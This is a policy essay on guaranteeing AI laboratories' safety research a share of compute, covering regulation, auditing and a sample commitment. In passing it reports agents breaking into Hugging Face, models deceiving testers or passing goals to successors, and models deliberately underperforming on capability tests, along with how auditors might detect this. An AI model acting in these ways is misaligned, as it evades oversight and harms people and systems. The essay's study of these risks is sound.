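Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and can enforce the shares. Anthropic could only roughly estimate its own safety share, so even the company might have trouble proving it had met a target of 14.8 percent.

Even with accurate labels, the regulator would have to account for capability spillover, which is progress in capability that results from safety work. Gan tests a case in which each chip used for safety advances capability by a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. Customers then get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose, so the regulator could require a larger safety share within the same limit. A regulator that doesn't know about the spillover sets the share too low, which leaves the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage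 points higher than necessary when customers can use all the released compute. In these tests, the regulator gains more from finding out whether safety work also speeds up capability than from finding out whether safety research is unproductive.

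## Arguments for and against guaranteeing safety research a share

A compute floor would require a laboratory to give safety research at least a stated share of its compute, even when managers would rather use the chips for something else. A company can promise this voluntarily, or a government can require it of every company. Which approach makes sense depends on why safety research gets too little compute.

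### Harm to people outside the company

If someone uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. The company that built the model may lose some customers or a lawsuit. Managers who weigh only the company's losses will therefore spend less on preventing such attacks than the public would want. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that without stricter rules, companies may collect the rewards of AI while "leaving society to deal with the consequences".

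Suppose a safety project needs $20 million of compute and would prevent expected losses of $10 million to the company and $50 million to everyone else. The project would prevent expected losses worth three times its cost, but leave the company $10 million worse off. Rivals may also benefit for free. Amodei hopes other companies will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and the more easily they can, the less any one company gains by paying for the research.

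Companies do bear some of the harm. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI lost weeks of training and came under heavy criticism. A government could use liability law to make companies bear more of the harm, and let them decide how to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

But a court can't collect more in damages than a company owns. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If people lost control of AI for good, there might be no court to hear the claim. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is not enough alone, and thezvi quotes him on this and agrees.

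This argument supports making companies spend more on safety, but it doesn't show that they should spend the money on compute or that a fixed share is the best rule. It could equally justify a tax that pays for public research.

### Research that can always wait

Leaders who care about safety may still put it off, because product deadlines come sooner than its benefits. Suppose a safety experiment needs a block of chips for three months, and the company would have to give up a launch worth $60 million. The managers value the result at $100 million if they start now, and at $10 million less for every quarter they wait, so the experiment is worth doing. But if they expect the next quarter to be quieter, waiting costs only $10 million and saves the launch. When the next quarter brings another launch, they reason the same way again. After five postponements the result is worth $50 million, less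 than a $60 million launch, and they can sensibly cancel the experiment.

A guarantee sets safety research's share of compute before leaders come under pressure to use it elsewhere. This helps only if leaders tend to underestimate that pressure and would face consequences for breaking the guarantee. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly ran short of compute after the company promised it a share in 2023, which suggests that an announcement is too weak a guarantee.

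Leaders who bind themselves also find it harder to respond to what they learn. A laboratory that catches its newest model deceiving testers may need far more than the fixed share for safety, and in a quiet period it may need less. If the share is only a minimum, the laboratory can still do more in an emergency, so the main drawback is the compute wasted in quiet periods. The minimum can also change in steps. For AI regulation in general, Bengio and colleagues favour requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A compute minimum that worked this way would still bind the leaders, because they would accept the steps in advance.

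People disagree about when safety research needs the most help. In Gan's model, safety compute is most useful early. The AI Futures Project thinks time gained late is more valuable, because by then AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in models that weak was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

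That comparison seems too strong. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its research agents a problem that came from the Superalignment team's 2023 experiments. Early work on weak models can at least define problems that researchers later solve with better tools.

### Keeping careful companies in the race

A laboratory that moves chips from capability research to safety will probably release its next model later, and may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't do the same. Employees wrote in the July 2026 open letter that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories to two prisoners who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures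 "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post that is very critical of the company.

A minimum share required of every laboratory would reduce this disadvantage. Gan's formula suggests that a company acting alone would delay an 18-month programme by about five and a half weeks if it moved 10 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety. A company with a lead of a few months could lose a good part of it, though probably not all.

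Some people object that a company has to stay at the frontier to do useful safety work, because it needs the most capable models to study and has more influence on other companies if it leads. Amodei calls this influence the "Race to the Top". He writes that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without leading. thezvi goes further and doubts that racing for the lead is worthwhile, since he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

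The objection is a good reason for a company not to give up too much compute on its own, but a weak reason to oppose a common floor, which would leave the laboratories in roughly the same order. A common floor would be unnecessary if the Race to the Top worked well enough, because rivals would copy the most careful company. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. But evaluators use very little of a company's compute, so this is weak evidence of whether rivals would match a promise to give safety research a tenth of their chips.

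A common minimum would also bind only the laboratories covered by the law that sets it. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. The AI Futures Project replies that a slower American frontier would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train on and less advanced methods to steal. Neither side has shown how large this effect would be.

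Tech Trenches complains that rules of the kind Amodei wants favour large companies. A firm that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests and a resident evaluator, while a newcomer has to pay for the same things with a fraction of the money. Reserving a percentage of compute for safety research avoids part of this problem, because a company with a tenth of the chips sets aside only a tenth as many. This requirement might still hurt the newcomer more if every chip it gives up makes catching up harder.

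### The call for one third

Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The 25 authors included leading AI researchers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Science published the final version in May 2024.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper in Science, argued that companies were putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. It cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. It said that problems such as models producing false but convincing answers were unlikely to disappear as models improved, but that more effort might bring progress because researchers had done comparatively little work on many of them. It also argued that being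 unprepared was likely to do far more harm than preparing too early.

These reasons support a large increase, but not any particular number. The paper doesn't calculate what a third would achieve compared with, say, a fifth. It describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, so the number seems to reflect a judgement that safety deserves about the same weight.

The call is about budgets and doesn't mention a share of compute. A third of OpenAI's research and development expenses for 2025 was about $6.3 billion. The company spent more than that on things other than compute, so it could in principle have met the target without giving safety researchers any compute.

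A third of research compute alone would have been about 17 percent of all OpenAI's compute that year, because research used roughly half of the total. Anthropic would have had to increase safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold, from about 6 percent to 33 percent. But Bengio and colleagues may define safety research more broadly than Anthropic did. They include defences against misuse and ways to make AI reflect the values of different populations.

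A share of spending measures effort rather than results, so a laboratory could spend a third of its budget on safety and learn little. Supporters can answer that nobody has a good measure of results. Benchmark scores can keep rising after a model has stopped getting safer, as seemed to happen with deception in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, so a company rewarded for its scores might spend its compute on raising them without making its models safer. Until better measures exist, a rule about compute can at least make research possible, though it can't show that a model is safe.

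Safety teams may also lack good uses for so many chips. Compute is what limits some teams but not others, and AI research agents have made it easier to use more. Bengio and colleagues wrote that safety problems cannot be solved "by simply using more computing power to train bigger models". That statement concerns compute for capability research, so it is not an argument against a compute floor. A safety team might instead use compute to train fifty faulty models and see whether its tests catch them. A fivefold increase in one year might still be too fast, but a laboratory could phase it in over several years while it hired people to direct the work.

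Companies can reply that safety is part of ordinary model development. OpenAI groups alignment with post-training, and the AI Futures Project, which supports a floor, expects most research to mix safety with capability. A separate budget could do harm if it led the people who train models to treat safety as another team's job. A floor is therefore most useful for research that no product team has a reason to fund, such as studying how a future model might hide its intentions. It adds less to work that already helps the company sell the model, such as teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

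### Leaving the decision to managers

Managers know more than a regulator about which experiments are promising, and they can move chips within days. A fixed share set by people who know less might send chips to weak projects while good ones elsewhere in the company went without. OpenAI and Anthropic shifted resources to safety in 2026 without any law requiring it. Altman said this shift would have a cost but would be worth it to keep people confident that American companies develop AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

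Managers have the information to divide compute, but they also have a motive to give safety research too little. Their shifts in 2026 followed public incidents, so those shifts are weak evidence of what managers would do in a year with a strong rival and no incidents. Outsiders also can't easily check managers' claims about what they have done. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run the company delayed, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. The blog still says the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had also described one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

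Amodei, who runs one of these companies, wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Slowing capability research

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved, he thought, like a fanatical collective that would have been far more dangerous with greater abilities. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

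The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would admit independent evaluators, who could check whether the companies kept their other promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei thought companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time.

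Slowing capability development and guaranteeing compute would help safety research in different ways. Suppose a safety team has 5,000 chips, and its laboratory expects to reach a dangerous level of capability in one year. The team can use 43.8 million chip-hours before then. Doubling its chips or delaying the dangerous level by a year would raise that to 87.6 million. The delay would also give the researchers twice as long to think and check their results, which matters more if the team is short of people than if it is short of chips.

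A slowdown, like the pauses of 2026, doesn't determine where the freed compute goes. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei expects companies to put more resources into alignment, interpretability, testing and running their operations carefully. In November he proposed five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists in full. They cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a wait before new models help build their successors, and safety standards that rise with capability, but none sets a share of compute for safety.

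The plan also needs more cooperation than a compute floor at a single company would. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, the division of compute inside the laboratories might hardly change.

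### Limiting the risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally set a limit on risk and let each company decide how to stay below it. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the probability that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. In the group's example, three companies are each allowed a risk of roughly 1 percent a month, which gives about a 40 percent chance of at least one catastrophe after 17 months. The group admits that the risk is enormous, and contrasts it with the American limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

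A company under such a limit could choose whatever reduced risk most cheaply, including steps that a compute floor gives it no reason to take. If the company caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor, it could withdraw the model, which would do more good than giving a safety team more chips. It could also adopt a design that needed ten times as much compute but was easier to control.

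The proposal depends on assessors who can estimate these risks and withstand pressure from the companies. A government could also misuse it against a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a percentage that applies to every company. And a company that has to keep next month's risk low may neglect research that won't produce results for three years. For these reasons the group also proposes simpler rules that governments could introduce sooner, including a 25 percent floor for safety and a 70 percent floor for serving customers. A floor could also be used alongside a risk limit to protect long-term research.

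The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to wait for more evidence before moving any compute. It would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. The government would encourage a company to move resources from that research to safety work or serving customers only if the company crossed a threshold. This avoids moving compute unnecessarily if the danger never appears. But safety projects take time to produce results, so a company that started them only at the threshold might get the answers too late.

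### Paying for research outside the companies

Governments and charities could pay for safety research themselves. Bengio and colleagues addressed their call for a one-third share to public funders as well as companies, and suggested prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones raises the idea of a tax on GPUs to fund safety research. Such a tax would make the companies pay without letting them choose the projects. Independent researchers also don't have to compete with product launches and have no reason to hide embarrassing results.

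They would need a lot of money to match a laboratory's resources. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that evaluates AI models. If the centre spent all $84 million renting H100 chips at $2 an hour each, it could run about 4,800 of them for a year, less than a tenth of the number that Anthropic's safety research is roughly estimated to use.

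The AI Futures Project suggests that a company could meet its compute floor by donating compute to independent non-profit organisations. The non-profits would get compute without having to raise money for it, and the company could not postpone their experiments. For some of the most useful work, they would still need the company to give them access to its unreleased models.

### Facts and values

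Many of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could test how much extra chips help by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they find. Laboratories could publish how often managers postpone safety experiments, and for how long. Finding out how quickly rivals would take advantage of a careful company is harder, but each voluntary delay provides some evidence. Someone who opposes a floor because they think safety teams can't use the chips should change their mind if experiments show otherwise.

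Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose that a six-month delay would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, but would also delay cures that could have saved 10 million people. With 8 billion people alive, the lower risk saves 8 million lives on average. Someone who counts only people alive today would narrowly reject the delay, while someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent would readily accept it. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes both considerations seriously.

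People also disagree about who may impose a risk on others. A company's managers might honestly conclude, perhaps correctly, that the benefits of faster development outweigh a small chance of catastrophe. Many people would still object that the managers had no right to take that chance for everyone else. Others would worry more about letting a government decide how a private company uses its computers.

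## How a guaranteed share could be defined, audited and enforced

A company can raise its reported safety share by relabelling some of its ordinary work as safety research. Any rule that guarantees a minimum share of compute has to make this difficult, or companies will meet it without changing how they use their compute.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

If a company trains a model to follow instructions more closely, the model becomes less likely to delete files its user wanted to keep, which makes it safer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) treats instruction-following as safety research that helps people use AI for defence. But customers also pay for a model that does what they ask, and it is also a better research assistant for the team building its successor. The company could honestly record the training as safety work, as product development,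 or as half of each.

The imaginary laboratory has 100,000 chips, of which 5,000 go to safety, 20,000 to a final training run and 15,000 to capability experiments. To meet a 25 percent floor, it needs 25,000 safety chips. It could add the missing 20,000 without changing what any chip does. It would count half of the training run as safety, because that part teaches the model to be honest and obedient, and two thirds of the experiments, because they make models more reliable.

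Capability spillover would remain even if every label were accurate. Interpretability researchers might discover why a model loses track of long tasks, and the training team could use that finding to build a stronger model. An auditor can correct false labels but can't prevent real safety results from also improving capabilities.

Gan cites research showing that compute is detectable and countable, that monitoring chips could verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can see whether a job is training or inference. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because both may consist of training a model on the same chips. A regulator would therefore find it easier to check how much compute serves customers than how much goes to safety.

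### The AI Futures Project's floors

The AI Futures Project drafted its proposal in about a week in August 2026 and calls it tentative. Under the proposal, the American government would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Both figures are examples, and they would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, including the final training runs.

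The floor for customers is meant to slow capability research while letting companies earn money. Anthropic would have to at least double its customers' share, since paying and free customers together accounted for at most about a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If customers didn't want that much more compute, the company would have to lower its prices or leave chips idle.

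A company could also use its customers to get around the floor. It could sell inference to an outside firm, which would use the model to produce training data and sell the data back. Or it could train its next model on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

If the minimum share of compute reserved for customers were set at 100 percent, the rule would pause training. The group suggests this as a stopgap that a government could impose with little preparation. Companies could still produce training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

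The group assumes in its forecasts that safety research also advances capability. It counts the 25 percent of compute used for safety as adding the equivalent of 5 percent to capability research, which doubles the effective amount of capability research from 5 to 10 percent of the company's compute.

Because of this risk, the safety floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow even if a company effectively spent all of it on capability. The government would adjust the rules until the compute produced safety results without too much progress in capability, and only then raise the floor to around 25 percent. The group also recommends that companies and the government try a floor of 5 to 20 percent soon, mainly to learn how much the companies should have to publish.

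### Publication in place of a ruling

The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator who knows less than the company would struggle to separate safety research from capability research. It prefers a rule that avoids this problem by letting a company count any research towards the safety floor if the company publishes the results and the code.

Requiring a company to publish what it develops on its safety compute makes cheating less profitable. Suppose a company could develop a cheaper training method worth $50 million if kept secret and $5 million if its rivals had it too. Developing the method on safety compute would forfeit most of that value. The company would do better to use its capability compute for the method and its safety compute for work it doesn't mind sharing.

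This discourages companies from counting secret capability research toward the safety budget, but it doesn't encourage them to choose the most useful safety research. Once a company has to set the compute aside, it may prefer projects that also improve its products a little, even if rivals can copy them. A company that is behind may also lose less by publishing a capability result than the leader would. Any capability research that companies published would help everyone, including laboratories in other countries.

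Too much openness could also make the safety research worse. If researchers had to publish all their code, the company might not let them use its real training software or newest methods, and they would be studying a system unlike the one it sells. The group therefore suggests these rules:

- The company publishes the results of every job it counts as safety research.
- It publishes the code too, except for parts approved in advance, such as code that would reveal the design of its model.
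- Researchers can ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in a particular case.
- The auditors see the full records and make sure that the company publishes any progress in capability.

Some safety results would also be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. The auditors would have to exempt these without letting companies use danger as an excuse to hide ordinary research.

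A METR employee who worked on the organisation's review of AI companies makes a stronger case for openness on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If companies published all their research, outsiders could check whether a company was keeping to a rule, and nobody would need to define every borderline case in advance. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at spotting violations, because they have the most relevant knowledge and a motive to complain. The same would apply on a smaller scale to published safety research, since a rival's engineers would quickly notice a "safety" project that was really about faster training.

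The employee calls total openness "a very tall order" because it would destroy much of the value of the companies' secrets and give up a large part of the American lead over China. The employee considers a regime based on auditors more likely, though it would leave outsiders less sure of what the companies were doing.

### Auditors who classify the work

The AI Futures Project thinks an alternative with less publication would be nearly as good. Auditors would check that the company used the compute for safety research, and would estimate how much it could gain by using any capability findings in its main models. The government would then adjust the floor according to that gain.

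For either version, the group wants auditors to have about as much access as a trusted employee. METR's experience shows why. For its review, it had to send companies written questions, each obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI, and could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and the companies decided what METR had to keep confidential. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything. A friend of the employee compared the review to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

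An auditor restricted in this way could ask what share of compute went to safety, but would have to accept the company's answer. An auditor with staff access could open the records of a large job, read the code and ask the people who ran it what they were trying to find out. METR carries out this kind of audit and so has an interest in recommending it, but its account of the questionnaires is specific and matches the complaint that laboratories have withheld full access from evaluators.

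Staff can also report cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify the customer floor, if the penalties were harsh. The Institute for Progress likewise thinks a government may already be able to enforce domestic rules by threatening legal action, without new technology. Agreements between rival countries would be harder to verify, and might need devices that monitor the connections between chips.

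A company could still bribe officials to ignore violations of a compute floor. But the AI Futures Project argues that this would be easier to expose than a biased estimate of risk, because records would show how much compute went to each use. This advantage is greater for the customer floor than for a safety floor that depends on auditors' judgement.

### Slowing progress at the wrong stage

The AI Futures Project criticises its own floors because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous.

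The effect arises because AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's model of an 18-month programme, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. If a floor halved the speed of research at every level of capability, it would add 15 months to the first half and only three to the second. A government would have to raise the floors as models improved to gain more time at the end.

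The group wants the government to measure the capabilities of companies' unreleased models and adjust the floors accordingly. A company might then train its models to do badly on the tests to avoid a stricter floor. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training a model further on the test tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it trained models to do badly.

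Another option is to make companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The group calculates that this would slow progress less than the floors at first and more later. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a milder version, but it exempts safety work, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as safety. One of the group's solutions is to combine the rule with a published safety allocation and allow newer models to be used for safety research only within that allocation. Auditors would then only have to check which budget a job came from.

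### The records an audit needs

To calculate safety's share, an auditor has to know how many chips the company has, how long each job used them and what each job was for.

The record of the total stock should list every chip the company owns or rents, with its type and the date it became available. Otherwise, a company could raise its reported safety share by leaving out a data centre. Most laboratories rent their chips, so an auditor could compare the list with cloud providers' bills.

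The job log should give each job's purpose, its start and end times, the number and type of chips it used, the team that ran it and the model involved. It should also record interruptions, which would show whether product teams were taking chips back from safety teams. Staff should record the purpose before the job starts, when they don't yet know whether the company will miss its quarterly target.

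An auditor can then compare the two records. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logged jobs add up to 50 million, the chips spent the other 22 million idle, under repair or running unlogged jobs, and the company should be able to explain which.

An auditor could check a random sample of jobs, since there would be too many to read them all. Suppose the company labels 5 million chip-hours as safety research. The auditor picks 200 of those jobs at random, giving larger jobs a proportionally higher chance, and finds that 30 were product work. This suggests that about 15 percent of the safety chip-hours are mislabelled, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which puts the true total between 4 and 4.5 million. The auditor should also sample the other jobs, in case staff have labelled safety research as something else.

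Chan and colleagues think frontier companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan large training runs. Sorting it by purpose is harder. They suggest using one AI classifier to label the jobs submitted to a cluster and another to label records of how staff use AI agents. These classifiers would make labels more consistent, but someone would still have to decide how to label work on instruction-following.

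### The GovAI metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose 14 metrics to track how far AI automates AI research and what effects this has. Two of the metrics measure how companies divide compute or spending on compute, and three others involve compute.

| Metric | What it measures | Use in checking a safety floor |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute usage | Compute for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and outside customers | Could check a customer floor, but has no category for safety |
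| Capital share of research spending | Compute costs as a percentage of all research and development costs | Shows whether a promise about budgets would also provide chips |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score | Could help to estimate the value of spillover |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Staff numbers by team, with compute budgets as one possible sign of performance | Could show how much compute each safety researcher has |
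| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI systems influence decisions, including the division of compute between teams | Shows how the company made the decision, but not the resulting share |

The capital share is easy to calculate from figures companies already have. By the earlier estimate of its spending on research compute, OpenAI's capital share was about 43 percent in 2025.

The distribution of compute is the metric closest to what an auditor needs, but its categories do not separate safety from capability, because Chan and colleagues wanted to measure automation. "Evaluation" could include both a test for dangerous behaviour and an ordinary test of programming skill, and "experimentation" could include any kind of research. A government could adapt the metric by asking companies to report how much of the compute in each category went to safety research.

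Companies are likely to resist publishing these figures. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. They suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly with the figures combined into industry-wide totals. An industry total would not show whether one company had met its floor, so the auditor, at least, would need each company's figures.

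Chan and colleagues also warn that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might misreport it. They suggest that independent organisations confirm the results or collect some of the data using a common method.

### What existing rules require

The European Union has come closest to a rule on safety compute. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from those models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

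Measure 8.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company's management to oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources must be appropriate to the risks, and the measure lists "computational resources" along with staff, money and access to information. A signatory whose evaluators had no compute would therefore have trouble showing that it was following the code.

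But the code sets no amount or percentage. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which is open to dispute. The measure covers people with assigned responsibilities for managing risk. A team studying how to control much more capable future models might not be among them, so a company could perhaps satisfy the measure by giving enough compute to testing and monitoring alone.

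Signatories also have to keep records that the EU's AI Office can request. These include detailed descriptions of the company's evaluations and safety measures, and its key decisions about managing risk. The code doesn't require a log of computing jobs or a count of chip-hours. An official could use the records to ask how the company decided what resources were appropriate, but probably couldn't calculate safety's share of compute from them.

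METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for companies that is based mainly on the EU code, has a section on allocating appropriate resources. A company that adopted such a document could make this general duty specific by stating a guaranteed share of compute in that section.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, give an internal team the power to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

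None of the accord's commitments sets an amount of compute for safety. Monitoring models during training and use will take some compute, but a company could comply with the accord without giving any to research on new safety methods. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to choose a common way of counting safety compute.

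California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish documents explaining how they manage severe risks, including risks from models used inside the company. Chan and colleagues quote the California law as covering "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Neither law sets a minimum share of compute for safety research. The Institute for Progress says that federal and state laws require companies to disclose very little about how they do AI research, including how they divide compute. California's law also protects some whistleblowers, which could help if a company lied about its safety work in a way that created a catastrophic danger.

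The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among types of training, other research and customers, but doesn't think the law should force them to. Its proposed breakdown, like the GovAI metric, has no separate category for safety. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines on how companies should divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would not bind anyone, but a court or a company's board could use them to judge whether the company had done enough.

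The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. If it passed, those summaries would be a good place to report compute figures that companies don't want their rivals to see.

### A promise of 20 percent in testable form

A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check a promise like OpenAI's 20 percent could write something like this:

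1. In every calendar quarter from January 2027 to December 2030, the company will use at least 20 percent of its available compute for safety research.
2. Available compute means all chip-hours, in H100-equivalents, on chips that the company owns or rents and can schedule. It includes idle chips and chips that serve customers.
3. Safety research means work to find, measure or reduce harmful behaviour in AI models. Researchers must record the purpose of each project before it starts and publish the results and code within six months, except for parts that the auditor agrees to withhold. Monitoring models in use, testing models for release and training models for sale do not count.
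4. The head of safety research, who must have no responsibility for products or capability research, decides what runs on this compute. Nobody else may interrupt its jobs. At least half of the compute must be on the newest type of chip that the company uses for training, and the researchers must have access to the company's most capable model.
5. Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, the company will publish the share it achieved. It will give an independent auditor its job log, its list of chips and the same access as a member of staff. The auditor will publish its own estimate of the share, which is final.
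6. If the company falls short, it will add one and a half times the missing chip-hours to its minimum for the next quarter. It may not start a final training run while it still owes any. An independent charity will sign this agreement with the company and may enforce it in court.

Measuring the share against all compute stops the company from shrinking the total by moving chips between research and customers. It also makes 20 percent a demanding promise, about five times the share that Anthropic's safety research is roughly estimated to get. A company that wanted to promise less could choose a lower percentage or a fixed number of H100-equivalents, and either would be as easy to test. The quarterly minimum prevents the company from putting off most of the compute until the last year.

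The definition of safety research excludes training any model for sale, including training it to follow instructions. An experiment comparing ten ways of teaching models to follow instructions could count, but only if the company shared what it learned with its rivals. The definition would also exclude some useful work, such as monitoring. The company might even cut back on monitoring to free chips for research that counts, so monitoring would need a separate rule.

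The fourth paragraph addresses complaints about how the Superalignment team was treated, including the report that most of its compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster. The requirement for a separate head of safety is based on the EU code, which recommends that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development.

Suppose the company has 100,000 H100-equivalents throughout a 90-day quarter, or 216 million chip-hours. Its minimum is 43.2 million. It reports 45 million, but the auditor finds that 6 million of those went to training a model for sale. The company is left with 39 million and owes 4.2 million, so its minimum for the next quarter rises by 6.3 million.

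The agreement requires the company to provide one and a half times what it missed because its compute is growing. If that compute quadruples every year, the company has about 41 percent more in the next quarter. The missing 4.2 million chip-hours were 1.9 percent of its compute when it should have provided them, but would be only 1.4 percent a quarter later. Providing 6.3 million takes about 2.1 percent, slightly more than the company kept by falling short. A company might still accept that for the sake of an important launch, so the agreement also stops it from starting its next final training run until it has provided the full amount.
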